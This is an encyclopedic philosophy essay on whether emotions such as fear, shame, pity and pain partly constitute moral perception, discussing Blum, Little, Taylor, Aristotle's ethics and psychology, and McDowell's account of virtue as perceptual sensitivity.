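# Do emotions help constitute moral perception? Fear, shame, pity and pain in seeing what matters

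## What does it mean to say that emotions partly constitute moral perception?

In ethics, moral perception means becoming aware of what matters morally in a particular situation without inferring it from a principle. For example, a man hears colleagues laughing at a new employee's accent, and it strikes him at once that this is cruel. Aristotle counted feeling the right things at the right times as part of virtue, and in the late twentieth century John McDowell revived the idea that a virtuous person sees situations differently from other people. Some philosophers in this tradition hold that emotion is part of moral perception. Their opponents think that emotion only helps people perceive what matters, follows the perception, or distorts it.

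People who say that emotions partly constitute moral perception use "perception" to include more than the five senses. In this wider sense, a person can also become aware of cruelty by feeling something about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* covers only the thesis that sensory experience directly justifies some moral beliefs, and leaves emotional versions aside.

### Joan, John and the shopping bags

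Lawrence Blum, in *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1994), imagines John and Joan sitting on a subway train. There are no free seats and a few passengers are standing, though the car isn't badly crowded. One of those standing is a woman in her thirties with two fairly full shopping bags. John knows she is there but pays her no particular attention, while Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, quote the case and add that Joan knows to offer her seat because she has noticed something John hasn't.

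Blum's point is about salience. A fact is salient to someone when it stands out to them as the one that bears on what to do. John may not have noticed that the woman is uncomfortable. Or he may have noticed, and could say so if a friend asked him, but her discomfort seems to him no more relevant to whether he stays in his seat than the colour of her coat. These two failures are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute over emotion is about which of them feeling corrects.

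The woman's discomfort is a morally relevant property, which Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, explains as a property that makes an act right or wrong, kind or cruel. Vance and Werner call this a "moral difference-maker" and think that almost any perceptible feature can become one in the right setting. For example, a traffic light's being red usually has no moral significance, but it matters a great deal when a car has just hit someone crossing the road. Morally relevant properties are usually non-moral, though Hutton notes exceptions, such as when an act is unforgivable partly because it was cruel. The unkindness of letting the woman stand, by contrast, is an evaluative property, because calling something unkind evaluates it.

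A creature can perceive the relevant property without perceiving the evaluative one. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, distinguishes moral perception from merely perceiving a moral phenomenon, which a dog can do. A dog in that subway car might well notice that the woman was struggling.

The scene doesn't say what Joan feels. She might feel a pang of sympathy, mild guilt about her seat, or nothing she could name. Readers tend to assume she feels the pang. What does it contribute to her moral perception?

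### Four claims, from weak to strong

Someone who says that emotion "matters to" moral perception could mean any of the following. "Affect" here means states that feel good or bad, such as emotions, moods and the unpleasant side of pain.

1. Accompaniment: people who perceive what is morally salient usually feel something as they do so. Joan has her pang while she notices.
2. Direction: affect causes the perceiving or steers it. A flicker of concern draws Joan's eye to the woman's hands.
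3. Acquisition: nobody could have come to perceive such things without having had feelings. Joan learned what discomfort calls for partly by feeling sorry for people.
4. Constitution: affect is part of what perceiving moral salience is. Take away everything Joan feels and she no longer perceives what she perceived.

Accompaniment is the least informative claim. It concerns what usually happens, so one person who saw what mattered and felt nothing wouldn't refute it, but a long run of such cases would. Even if it is true, the feeling could be a by-product, like the heat from a light bulb.

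There is a good case for the direction claim. *Emotion, Moral Perception, and Character* (2001), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, clearly states the claim that emotions affect our moral perceptions by directing and focusing our attention. Hutton describes how this might happen. An initial emotional response captures attention, which brings in more detail about whatever set the emotion off. The emotion then grows, fades or changes in light of that detail, and attention is held in place until the person's appraisal settles. After the initial capture, fear, for example, keeps attention fixed on the threat, whereas happiness widens it. A psychologist could refute the direction claim by changing what people feel, holding everything else steady, and finding that they noticed just the same things, or by showing that the feeling always arrives after the noticing.

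Even if nobody manages that, the constitutive claim doesn't follow, and one of Hutton's own examples helps show why. Someone starts to get angry at a remark, looks harder at the speaker, notices a wry smile, and realises that the mockery was friendly. The anger led the person to see this, and they still see it after the anger fades. A defender of constitution can fairly answer that a smile is only a non-moral detail, and that feeling is part of perceiving a remark *as* an insult. But then the evidence about attention no longer supports the constitutive claim, because that evidence was about details.

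The claim that people need emotions to acquire moral perception would be false if someone who had never had the relevant emotions could pick out what matters in unfamiliar situations as well as anyone else. Here too, the claim could be true without emotions being part of moral perception. Most people learn to talk by hearing others talk, but a woman who goes deaf at forty can still talk, so hearing isn't part of talking even though she needed it to learn.

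The last of the four claims, constitution, is the most vulnerable to counterexamples. It concerns what perceiving moral salience *is*, so one coherent case of somebody perceiving it in full with no affect would refute it, even if the case were imaginary. It is also the easiest to defend unfairly, because whenever a critic describes an unfeeling perceiver, the defender can reply that this person doesn't really perceive. That reply is convincing only if the defender can say what the person misses without just repeating that she lacks the feeling. The defender could, for example, point to a new case she would get wrong or a reason she would fail to recognise as one.

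### Why correlations don't settle it

Much of the evidence in this area comes from psychology and concerns moral judgement. In *Moral Judgements and Emotions*, Pölzler distinguishes four claims that researchers base on it: that emotions occur together with moral judgements, influence them, are causally sufficient for them, and are causally necessary for them. None of these, not even the last, amounts to the claim that emotions partly constitute moral judgements, just as oxygen is causally necessary for thinking without being part of a thought.

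Jesse Prinz and Hanno Sauer have argued that emotions constitute moral judgement because they are both necessary and sufficient for it. As Eggers (2022) sets out the argument in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, it needs a linking premise, that if emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, then they constitute it. Eggers finds no compelling evidence that emotions are either necessary or sufficient, and thinks that the conclusion wouldn't follow even if they were both. He seems right about that last point, at least if the linking premise is meant as a logical truth. Thunder and lightning, for example, always occur together, but thunder is a pressure wave in the air and lightning is not part of it.

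As Eggers reads him, Prinz makes the weaker claim that constitution is the best explanation of why emotion and judgement go together so reliably. This is a respectable form of argument, but it requires Prinz to show that constitution explains the link better than each causal explanation does. Finding that the judgement disappears when the emotion does would not show this, because someone who thinks emotion merely causes the judgement would predict the same thing.

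Moral judgement, however, is different from moral perception. John could reason correctly from a principle about courtesy that he ought to offer his seat, without the woman's discomfort ever striking him. So emotions could partly constitute moral perception even if people often make moral judgements without emotion, and evidence about judgement bears on the claim about perception only indirectly.

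### Feeling something now, and being disposed to feel it

When Joan feels a pang of compassion, the pang is an episode, with a beginning and an end. Her being compassionate is a standing disposition, which she has even while asleep and which shows itself in pangs, among other things. Philosophers who write about emotion and moral perception shift between talking about episodes and talking about dispositions. Hutton proposes that virtuous people *tend* to respond to morally significant things with fitting emotions. That tendency is a disposition, but it is the episodes that capture attention and prompt beliefs. He also quotes Daniel Jacobson, who holds that a kind person's sensitivity consists of "affective dispositions", such as the tendency to feel pity.

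In *Moral Experience*, Hutton plainly states an episode view, that moral experiences consist of emotions. This makes emotion the whole of the experience, while the constitutive claim only needs it to be a part.

Taylor's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Affective Perception* (2010), gives the most developed argument for an episode view of this general kind. Taylor begins with what bodily feelings in emotion are like. He holds that nobody can fully describe how the body feels in fear, for instance, without mentioning the impression that the feared thing makes on it, or describe that impression without mentioning how the body feels. He then argues that the properties these feelings present are response-dependent, which means that they depend jointly on what objects are like and on what the creatures perceiving them are like, as colours do on one well-known view. He concludes that responding to such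 a property with the appropriate feeling is both necessary and sufficient for perceiving it. This conclusion doesn't rest on a pattern found in data, so the thunder objection doesn't apply to it. On Taylor's account, there is no separate act of perceiving for the feeling to cause.

Both steps are open to doubt. Anyone who finds she can describe a pounding heart without mentioning the dog will reject the first, and the second depends on whether the comparison to colour holds. Taylor is also writing about the properties that emotions present in general, so applying the account to what is morally salient on a train would take more argument.

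Any episode view has to account for people who see what matters while staying calm. An experienced paramedic arrives at a crash, sees at once who is suffering most and what that demands, and feels little until she gets home. If she perceived what mattered at the crash, the feeling wasn't part of her perceiving it. A tempting repair is to say that her seeing the victim's pain as urgent partly consists in her disposition to be distressed if she had to leave him in the car.

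Read strictly, the constitutive claim requires episodes of feeling, because affective states are states that feel good or bad to be in, and a disposition doesn't feel like anything. The dispositional version is more believable, but it is a claim about the capacity to perceive moral salience, and it always risks turning back into the direction claim, with the disposition as one more background cause. To avoid this, its defenders have to show that a readiness to feel is part of what it is for a fact to strike someone as mattering, and it isn't obvious whether they can.

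### Little's two roles for affect

Margaret Little (1995), in *Seeing and Caring*, distinguishes two roles that affect might play, which correspond to the two ways John might be failing.

Little says that caring about people and about moral ends plays a "pivotal though contingent role" in making someone reliably aware of salient details. It is pivotal because morally important details are often small and impossible to list in advance, and people notice best what bears on the things they care about. Somebody indifferent to other passengers will miss a good deal about them. The role is contingent because other motives can make someone just as attentive. A pickpocket may watch a subway car for people who look tired and overloaded, and he may spot the woman's discomfort sooner than Joan does. So caring, in this role, belongs with the direction claim, and Little doesn't claim otherwise.

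Little makes the more ambitious claim that having various emotions and motives is necessary for "autonomous understanding" of moral concepts. Beck (2023) lays out her argument in *Attending to the Full Moral Landscape*, which applies Little's essay to environmental ethics. An observer could have every social, psychological and physical fact about a situation and view it with detachment, so that "all is seen but nothing is cared for". Nothing has escaped this observer's attention, yet Little thinks that something is still missing. Someone who sees torture as evil, and not only as painful, acknowledges its painfulness as a reason not to torture. On her view, acknowledging something as a reason for a response means already being moved by it to some degree. The pickpocket falls short in this way because he knows that the woman is uncomfortable but doesn't see her discomfort as a reason to help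 her.

The word "autonomous" matters in that formula because an indifferent person could learn to say "cruel" by copying others or asking them. But if Little is right, he couldn't see for himself what the cases have in common, or apply the word correctly to a new case on his own.

The weak point is the step from acknowledging a reason to being moved by it. Beck notes that Little takes for granted motivational internalism, the view that moral awareness brings motivation with it. A severely depressed man may recognise that his daughter's distress is a reason to comfort her, yet feel no motivation to do so. If he does recognise it, moral awareness doesn't always bring motivation. Little could reply that she asks that a person *possess* certain emotions and motives, and that he may still possess them while his illness keeps them inactive. But this reply turns the second role she gives emotion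 into a thesis about what it takes to have moral concepts. That thesis is stronger than a claim about acquiring those concepts if the emotions have to remain after the learning is done, but it is weaker than the claim that feeling is part of each act of perceiving. So someone could accept it and still think that the paramedic saw everything at the roadside.

### What an emotion answers to

Feeling can be part of perceiving something only if it can get that thing right or wrong. Philosophers explain how emotions do this by distinguishing an emotion's target from its formal object. The target is the particular thing the emotion is directed at. The formal object is the evaluative property that makes the emotion fitting, such as danger for fear, the shameful for shame, and a serious misfortune for pity. Hutton's examples are an offence for anger and, for guilt, a wrongdoing for which the person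 is culpable. When a postman fears a dog, the dog is the target and danger is the formal object. His fear is fitting if the dog is dangerous and unfitting if it is old and toothless.

A fitting emotion isn't always useful. A climber's fear of a long drop fits the drop but may loosen her grip. Fear can also be justified by the evidence without being fitting, since the postman might have excellent grounds for fearing a dog that turns out to be harmless.

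A person perceives nothing through an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, just as nobody can see a lake that isn't there. So the constitutive claim can only be that *fitting* feelings are sometimes part of perceiving. But fit doesn't show whether this claim or one of its rivals is correct, because fear of a real danger is fitting both when the person detects the danger through the fear and when they become afraid only after recognising the danger in some other way.

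Pain is harder to fit into this scheme than fear, shame and pity, which are about something: the dog, one's own conduct, another person's bad luck. A toothache is located in a tooth but isn't obviously about the tooth, and it would be odd to tell a sufferer that her toothache was unfitting. Some philosophers hold that pains represent bodily damage, which would bring them closer to emotions. Taylor complains that English-speaking philosophers have traditionally modelled all feelings on itches, pains and tickles, treating them as brute sensations that reveal, at most, the state of a person's own body. He thinks touch is a better model for emotion, since a single feeling in the fingertips can be of both the fingers and the table. His complaint leaves the traditional description of pain itself more or less unchallenged.

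Pain also has an unpleasant side, which makes it a form of affect, so the four claims cover it along with the emotions, but it can't play the same part in them. The ache in the other woman's arms is the morally relevant property Joan becomes aware of, and Joan doesn't feel that ache herself. If one of her own feelings helps constitute her awareness of it, that feeling will be something like pity or concern. Her own past pains may still have taught her what an ache is like and why anyone would want it to stop, which would put them under acquisition.

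## How did Aristotle connect feeling with seeing what a situation calls for?

Aristotle, who taught in Athens in the fourth century BC, thought that good people feel the right things and see situations correctly, and that the same upbringing gives them both abilities. He never explicitly asked whether feeling is part of moral perception. Most of his account is in his *Nicomachean Ethics*, which scholars cite by book and chapter, so II.6 means book two, chapter six.

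In II.6 Aristotle observes that people can feel fear, anger or pity too much or too little. Virtue involves feeling them "at the right times, with reference to the right objects, towards the right people". The right amount depends on the person and the situation, so it can't be found by taking an average or applying a formula. If ten pounds of food is too much for a man and two pounds too little, his trainer won't automatically order six. Six might be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. To judge how angry she should be with a friend who forgot to collect her children from school, a mother has to consider how long they waited, what kept him, and whether he has done it before.

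### Habit, pleasure and pain

Aristotle thought that people are born without the virtues but able to acquire them. Throwing a stone into the air ten thousand times won't make it rise by habit, but people who keep facing danger become cowardly or brave by getting used to feeling fear or confidence there.

The training changes people's feelings as well as their behaviour. In II.3 Aristotle treats the pleasure or pain that comes with an act as a sign of character. If two men turn down a third helping, the one who is glad to is temperate and the one who resents it is self-indulgent. Aristotle agrees with Plato that a good education teaches children to enjoy and be pained by the things they should. Pleasure needs this attention because people do bad things to get it and avoid noble acts that are painful. People have also felt pleasure since infancy, and they judge their actions by it.

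Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, follows Myles Burnyeat's reading, which McDowell also adopted. On this reading, the learner gradually becomes able to explain why an act is good, as well as to recognise that it is. By the end, her wanting to do good and her reasons for doing it are inseparable. The process could instead be mere conditioning, with pleasure as the reward, but a remark in Book VII fits Burnyeat's reading. Aristotle writes that people who have just begun a science can string its phrases together but don't yet know it, because the knowledge has to become part of them and that takes time. A child who says "sharing is kind" but won't share her biscuits is in much the same position.

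### How character affects what appears good

In III.4 Aristotle asks whether people wish for what is good or for what appears good to them. He answers that everyone wishes for what appears good, but that what appears good to a good person really is good, while a bad person may wish for anything. Similarly, things that taste sweet to a healthy person may taste bitter to a sick one. He thinks each state of character has its own ideas of what is noble and pleasant, and that most mistakes come from pleasure, which "appears a good when it is not".

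These appearances matter because deliberation has to start from something it doesn't supply. In III.3 Aristotle says that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, takes healing as the aim and deliberates about how to achieve it. People also perceive particular facts, such as whether something is bread or whether it is properly baked, rather than deliberating about them.

So a corrupted person can reason well and still act badly. Suppose the treasurer of a sailing club has grown up enjoying spending more than anything else. She sees the club's savings as an opportunity, and her plan for moving the money without anyone noticing may be flawless. In VI.5 Aristotle points out that pleasure and pain corrupt only judgements about what to do, not beliefs about, for example, the angles of a triangle. Someone they have corrupted no longer sees the end he should act for. He can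 still find means to any end, an ability Aristotle calls cleverness. But Aristotle thinks the right end is evident only to a good person, so nobody can have practical wisdom (*phronesis*, the ability to deliberate well about how to live) without being good.

This is at least the acquisition claim from the previous section, because people come to see the right ends through having had the right pleasures and pains. Aristotle evidently goes further and thinks the trained feelings have to stay in place afterwards, though as a state of character. In II.5 he distinguishes such states from passions because passions move people, whereas virtues and vices dispose them in a certain way. The treasurer's bad character affects how the savings look to her even when she feels little about money. His account of ends therefore favours the dispositional version of the constitutive claim, and shares its difficulty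 of explaining how a disposition could be part of an act of perceiving.

### Particular cases and the eye of experience

Besides having the right end, a person needs to recognise the situation she is in. Aristotle says in II.9 that it is hard to determine how angry to be, with whom, over what and for how long. He adds that reasoning can't settle how far someone may stray from the right amount before he deserves blame, because this depends on particular facts, and "the decision rests with perception". He repeats the point about anger in IV.5.

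These lines describe using perception to judge anger, though people often cite them as the origin of the idea that emotion is a way of seeing. A man who asks himself whether he was too hard on his brother is assessing his anger, and he may well do so better once he has calmed down.

In VI.8 Aristotle adds that practical wisdom deals with the "ultimate particular", the thing to do here and now, which people grasp by perception and can't demonstrate. He compares this perception to seeing that the figure in front of one is a triangle, and distinguishes it from perceiving colours by sight or sounds by hearing. In VI.11 he advises listening to the opinions of older and experienced people even when they can't prove them, since "experience has given them an eye". He also says that people reach universal truths from particular cases, so perceiving cases well helps them understand ends too.

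Neither chapter mentions feeling. A chess master can see at a glance that an attack will fail, and he doesn't need to feel any emotion to see it. Eve Rabinoff argues in *Perception in Aristotle's Ethics* that what Aristotle has in mind should be called "ethical perception", because it presents particular things as good or bad and as occasions to act. She may be right that he needs some such capacity. But on her account perception gets its ethical dimension from intellect, so someone could accept her reading and still deny that feeling has any part in ethical perception.

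Rice (2000), in *Emotion, Perception, and Virtue*, gives emotion a more direct role. She takes Aristotle to hold that having a virtue partly consists in having an emotional sensitivity that shapes how one sees the world. A generous person feels distress at other people's needs and notices chances to help that a stingy person may miss. Rice describes these emotions as drawing attention, which is the direction claim. She comes nearer to constitution when she suggests that, for people who jump into freezing lakes to save someone, the perception of dire need may register as a pounding heart. But the pounding might equally be a reaction to a need that the rescuer has already seen.

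Chapter IV.5 contains some evidence on each side. Aristotle reports that people who don't get angry when they should are thought fools, and that such a man "is thought not to feel things nor to be pained by them". The verb W. D. Ross translates as "feel" is *aisthanesthai*, the ordinary Greek word for perceiving, so the man who lacks the anger also seems to lack awareness of the insult. Yet "nor" makes the perceiving and the pain sound like two things. The same chapter also describes the good-tempered man as someone who tends to be unperturbed, so the paramedic who stays calm at a crash and sees everything that matters there wouldn't have surprised Aristotle much.

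### Phantasia, and what an emotion is

The best evidence for the constitutive claim comes from what Aristotle wrote about appearance. His word is *phantasia*, which translators render as "appearance" or "imagination", and it covers how a thing strikes someone, whether or not they believe it. In *On Dreams*, he gives the example of the sun, which looks only a foot across even to people who are sure it is far bigger. Likewise, a pebble held between crossed fingers feels like two to someone who can see that there is one. He infers that people judge with a different faculty from the one by which things appear to them.

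In the same chapter, Aristotle says that emotion changes how things appear to us. Because of a slight resemblance, a frightened coward thinks he sees the enemy approaching, and a man in love thinks he sees the person he desires. The stronger the emotion, the less resemblance is needed. Aristotle compares this to people with a fever, who sometimes see animals in the markings on a bedroom wall. Those who are only a little ill know that it is an illusion, while those who are worse actually move in response to the animals.

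In the second book of the *Rhetoric*, his treatise on persuasion, Aristotle defines several emotions as a pain or disturbance arising from the appearance of a particular sort of evil. For fear, the evil is a coming harm; for pity, someone else's undeserved misfortune; and for shame, one's own disgrace. The sort of evil corresponds to what philosophers now call the emotion's formal object. Not every emotion fits this pattern. Aristotle defines anger as a desire for revenge, accompanied by pain, at an apparent slight, and he says that hatred involves no pain.

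In the definitions, an appearance causes the pain, whereas in *On Dreams* the fear causes the appearance. Both can happen to the same sentry on the same night. A bush that looks a little like a man frightens him, and because he is frightened, he can mistake the next bush for a man even if it barely resembles one. But the feeling isn't part of the appearance in either case. If fear is a pain that arises from the appearance of danger, the danger has already appeared when the pain begins, as someone who thinks that emotions respond to perceived values would expect.

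A sentence in *On the Soul* III.7 gives the constitutive claim more support. Aristotle writes that to feel pleasure or pain is to exercise one's capacity for perception towards what is good or bad as such. If that applies to emotions, being pained by an insult is a way of perceiving it as bad, rather than a response to an earlier appearance of it as bad. But it may not apply to them, because Aristotle is discussing a capacity that humans share with other animals. A dog that yelps at a kick perceives something bad for the dog, which is very different from perceiving that a joke was cruel.

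### Judgement or appearance?

Scholars disagree about whether an Aristotelian emotion requires a judgement. William Fortenbaugh and Martha Nussbaum think it does. On this kind of reading, a man is angry only if he believes that someone has slighted him, and "appears" in the *Rhetoric* refers loosely to what he believes. John Cooper, Gisela Striker and Jessica Moss think it is enough for it to seem to him that he has been slighted, just as the sun looks small even to people who know it is large.

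The appearance reading easily explains how a woman can fear a house spider that she knows to be harmless. It also accounts better for anger in animals. Aristotle says in III.2 that irrational creatures share in appetite and anger, and in VII.3 that the lower animals have no universal judgement, but only imagination (again *phantasia*) and memory of particulars. If a bull can be angry through *phantasia* alone, then anger as such can't depend on judgement. An opponent could reply that VII.3 rules out only universal judgements, or that human anger is more complicated than a bull's.

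Moss (2009), in *Akrasia and Perceptual Illusion*, extends the comparison with the sun to akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. On her reading, akratic people's appetite pulls them towards what *phantasia* presents as good, while their rational desire pulls them towards what they believe, on reflection, to be good. In a later book, *Aristotle on the Apparent Good*, Moss argues that all appearances of goodness in Aristotle's ethics are literally quasi-perceptual, and she gives pleasure, rather than reason, the central role in them. This affects how to read the earlier claim that vice stops people seeing the right end. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, an "intellectual" reading takes vice to destroy people's beliefs about the end. On the "phantastic" reading, which Moss shares with Jakob Leth Fink, the right end no longer appears to them in this quasi-perceptual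 way.

Jamie Dow objects that an emotion involves more than things merely seeming so. Defenders of the appearance reading claim that it fits the *Rhetoric* better and gives Aristotle a better theory, but Dow (2009), in *Feeling Fantastic*, denies both claims. In *Feeling Fantastic Again*, Dow (2014) changed his mind about the role of *phantasia*, but he still holds that a person feeling a passion affirms that things are as the passion represents them. *On the Soul* III.3 supports this view, since Aristotle remarks there that people are affected at once when they believe something is terrible, but that when they merely imagine it they are like people looking at terrible things in a painting. Dow's opponents can answer that Aristotle is talking about images that people call up at will, whereas a sentry doesn't choose to see a man in the bush. The fever patients don't settle the matter either,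 because Aristotle never says whether those who know that the animals are an illusion are afraid of them.

Of the two main readings, the appearance reading supports the constitutive claim better. If an emotion depends on a prior belief that someone has been cruel, a person recognises the cruelty by forming that belief, and the pain comes afterwards. Even if the belief is part of the emotion, affect contributes nothing to the recognition, and the constitutive claim is about affect. An appearance is at least like a perception. But someone who accepts the appearance reading still has to add that the pain is *how* the cruelty appears. The definitions in the *Rhetoric* don't provide this, because in them the pain arises from the appearance.

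Dow may be more useful to a defender of the constitutive claim than Cooper or Striker. In *Passions and Persuasion in Aristotle's Rhetoric* he treats the passions as pleasures and pains that themselves represent things. If a pain can represent an act as cruel, then it can be part of grasping the cruelty, whether or not the person also has to affirm what the pain represents. The constitutive claim therefore depends mainly on whether the pain represents anything, which the scholars' dispute over judgement and appearance mostly does not address.

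### What Aristotle tells orators

Aristotle gives his one general definition of the emotions in II.1 of the *Rhetoric*, where he is telling speakers how to put an audience in the right frame of mind. He defines emotions as the feelings that "so change men as to affect their judgements", and that are attended by pain or pleasure. Jurors who feel friendly towards a defendant think that he did little wrong, if any, and hostile jurors think the opposite. People who are eager for something pleasant are sure that it will happen. These examples show only that emotions influence judgement, and someone who thinks that emotion has no part in moral perception could accept all of them.

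The 2010 conference paper *The Emotions' Impact On Audience Judgments And Decision-Making In Aristotle's Rhetoric* notes that Aristotle never specifically addresses how emotion comes to affect judgement. Perhaps he thought that a change of judgement is sometimes part of the emotion, since it is hard to be angry with someone without thinking that he has done something to deserve it. Or perhaps he told speakers only as much as they needed. An orator has to know what makes jurors angry, and with whom, but he doesn't need a theory of what anger is. So the definition neither refutes nor supports the constitutive claim, and anyone who wants to cite Aristotle in support of that claim has to rely on *On the Soul* and a contested reading of *phantasia*.

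The orator's jurors also raise the question of whose feelings to trust. Early in the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle warns that moving a juror to anger, envy or pity is like bending a carpenter's rule before using it. He uses the same Greek word for the rule, *kanon*, in III.4 of the *Ethics*, where the good man is the "norm and measure" of what is noble and pleasant. The two remarks are compatible if a speaker's tricks bend the rule and a good upbringing makes it straight. But Aristotle identifies a well brought up person partly by what pleases and pains them. If two people from different families disagree about whether a joke was cruel, and each feels as their parents taught them to, he offers no way to tell who sees it correctly without relying on somebody's trained responses.

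## What does McDowell say the virtuous person sees?

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that virtue is a kind of knowledge, and that having it means seeing situations in a distinctive way. He accepts that nobody can show, from outside a moral outlook, that holding it is rational, but he doesn't think this is a defect.

### Kindness as a kind of perception

McDowell's example is a kind woman, who reliably does the kind thing when the situation requires it. Her reason for acting is that the situation requires it, so she must be aware of the requirement each time, unlike a lioness defending her cubs out of blind instinct. McDowell says that she has a reliable sensitivity to such requirements, and that this is "a sort of perceptual capacity". She needn't think of driving her neighbour to hospital as kind, as long as it strikes her as the thing to do.

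McDowell then argues that this sensitivity is all there is to kindness. If someone needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, her act wouldn't show kindness. So a kind person's awareness of what the situation requires fully explains her act. A virtue is whatever state explains the acts that show it, and for kindness that state is the sensitivity.

Gentleness isn't enough for kindness, because it sometimes leads people to do the wrong thing. A teacher who lets a tearful boy keep a prize that another child won has spared his feelings, but the other child had a right to it. McDowell thinks that a genuine virtue produces only right conduct, so a kind teacher must be able to tell when a right matters more than someone's tears, and that takes fairness. Since any mixture of considerations can turn up in one situation, he concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without having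 them all. He takes "kindness" and "fairness" to name different ways of exercising a single complex sensitivity. Most people know someone who seems kind but unfair, and McDowell would have to say that this person is only gentle.

### Silencing and clouded perception

One objection is that two people might perceive a situation in the same way although only one of them acts well, so virtue would have to include something besides perception, perhaps a desire. McDowell replies that the person who fails to act well doesn't perceive the situation in quite the same way. Following Aristotle, he says that a weak-willed person does, in a way, see what a virtuous person sees, but that a desire to do something else clouds his appreciation of it.

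This sounds too convenient, since people often seem to act against what they clearly judge to be the better reason, and McDowell admits that they do. But his claim is about virtue in Aristotle's special sense, which differs from continence, or doing the right thing while having to overcome an inclination not to. Suppose that a soldier weighs the danger as a reason to run away and decides that he has a better reason to stay. McDowell thinks we can suppose that he also feels an inclination to run, as strong as the weight he gives the danger, which would make him merely continent. A truly brave soldier doesn't weigh the danger, because it has stopped counting as a reason to run. McDowell calls this silencing, as opposed to outweighing.

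The brave soldier still knows about the danger and still cares whether he lives. Whether courage requires him to stay depends partly on how serious the danger is. Courage might require him to hold a bridge while a village escapes, but not to save a crate of wine. The danger is silenced only if he sees that he is required to stay.

In *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, Nagase (2026) discusses another of McDowell's examples, a chance to be unfaithful. A continent man sees a chance to satisfy a desire, decides against it, and feels that he has lost something. A temperate woman may have just as strong a libido, and might even enjoy the affair, but the opportunity isn't salient to her.

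The idea of clouding doesn't easily fit every failure to act. The depressed father who doesn't comfort his daughter may have no competing desire. McDowell could say that depression itself keeps the father from fully seeing what the situation requires, since he says in a note that obstructive factors work this way. But then the only evidence that the father sees less clearly might be that he stays in his chair. McDowell claims only that weakness of will isn't a good enough reason to dismiss out of hand the idea that virtue is knowledge.

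### Rules and the number series

If virtue is knowledge, it seems people should be able to write it down as principles. They could then combine a principle, such as "comfort friends in trouble", with the fact that their friend Tom is in trouble, and deduce what to do. This view suits non-cognitivists, who think moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe facts. They can say that a virtuous person perceives only that Tom is in trouble, and that the principle records what she wants.

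McDowell thinks that nobody could write down what virtue requires as a set of principles, a thesis known as uncodifiability. However carefully someone drafted the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes strike the virtuous person as wrong, and not always because she had changed her mind.

McDowell denies that the virtuous person needs a rule in order to be consistent. Many philosophers would disagree, but he considers their view a prejudice and uses an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein against it. When a pupil who is adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, we naturally imagine something like clockwork in her mind that will make her write 1,002 after 1,000. But everything she has written so far is compatible with her going on to 1,004 and 1,008 and insisting that she is still doing the same thing. McDowell doesn't think this should worry anyone. He argues that the imagined clockwork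 does nothing to justify our confidence that she will write 1,002, because our only evidence for it is what she has already done. He thinks our confidence rests on what Stanley Cavell calls "the whirl of organism", meaning people's shared "routes of interest and feeling", including their senses of humour and of what is similar to what.

Even in arithmetic, going on in the same way depends on finding the same things similar, so it is no special objection to moral judgement that it depends on this too. In a moral disagreement, someone who runs out of arguments may be left saying "But don't you see?", and she may still be right. She can also describe the case again or explain the point of the disputed concept. McDowell counts these as appeals to reason, though they can't compel agreement as a proof can. He adds that hidden rules wouldn't make moral learning any less remarkable. Children see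 a few examples, hear a little about why each was the thing to do, and can then judge new cases. If they do this by following a universal formula, they must have guessed it from the same few examples.

The number series shows, at most, that judgement can be consistent without a rule to guarantee it. It can't show that morality has no rules, because adding 2 is itself a rule. For that, McDowell relies on Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and on his readers' experience of rules giving the wrong answer. A utilitarian, who thinks that one principle covers every case, may reply that people are mistaken when the principle strikes them as wrong. McDowell suspects that utilitarians want a decision procedure because they find it dizzying to be without one, but even if he is right about their motives, that doesn't refute their view.

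### Missing a party

McDowell gives the example of a woman who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends' welfare, together with her awareness that this friend is in trouble and would accept comfort, is enough to make sense of what she does. McDowell calls this the core explanation. But it would apply equally well if she had stayed with her friend while believing that she ought to be elsewhere. If she had promised to drive her father home from the party, for example, her concern for him could also have moved her, so a full explanation has to show why she acted on her concern for her friend.

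McDowell's full explanation therefore has two stages. In the first, she brings her conception of how to live to everything she knows about the evening that might give her a reason to act, including her friend's trouble and her father's lift, and arrives at a view of the situation in which her friend's trouble stands out. In the second, that salient fact engages her concern for her friends, and she stays. A fixed ranking of her concerns could replace the first stage, but uncodifiability rules out a ranking that covers every case in advance, so she has to see which fact matters tonight.

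A non-cognitivist will want to divide this perception into neutral awareness of her friend's trouble and a desire. McDowell asks which desire that would be. It can't be her concern for her friends, because she would have that even on a night when her father's lift was the salient fact. Her conception of how to live is a better candidate, and McDowell agrees that it is a motivational state. But nobody can codify it, so we can't say what it is without describing how she sees situations like this one. It therefore can't be a separate ingredient that turns neutral awareness into perception of salience. Nor does he think the desire could be like hunger, which anyone can understand from outside. He finds it highly implausible that all the concerns behind virtuous acts are like that.

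This argument shows that people can't describe the motivational part of the perception separately, but it is less clear that no separate part exists. A wine merchant may be able to explain what she likes only by pointing to examples. Tasting and liking are still different states, because she could stop liking the wines and still tell them apart. To show that perceiving salience is similar, a non-cognitivist would need an example of someone who was no longer moved at all but could still pick out the fact that mattered.

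McDowell also considers a subtler opponent, who grants that the perception can't be divided. This opponent points out that people see situations this way only because of their emotions and appetites, and infers that they aren't perceiving anything real. In 1979 McDowell said he couldn't deal with this objection properly, but he returned to it in several later essays.

### Thick concepts

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell discusses what philosophers now call thick concepts, such as cruelty and courage, which seem to describe and evaluate at once. A non-cognitivist may say that "cruel" picks out acts of a certain descriptive kind and adds disapproval. If so, an outsider who doesn't understand the disapproval should be able to learn which acts the word applies to.

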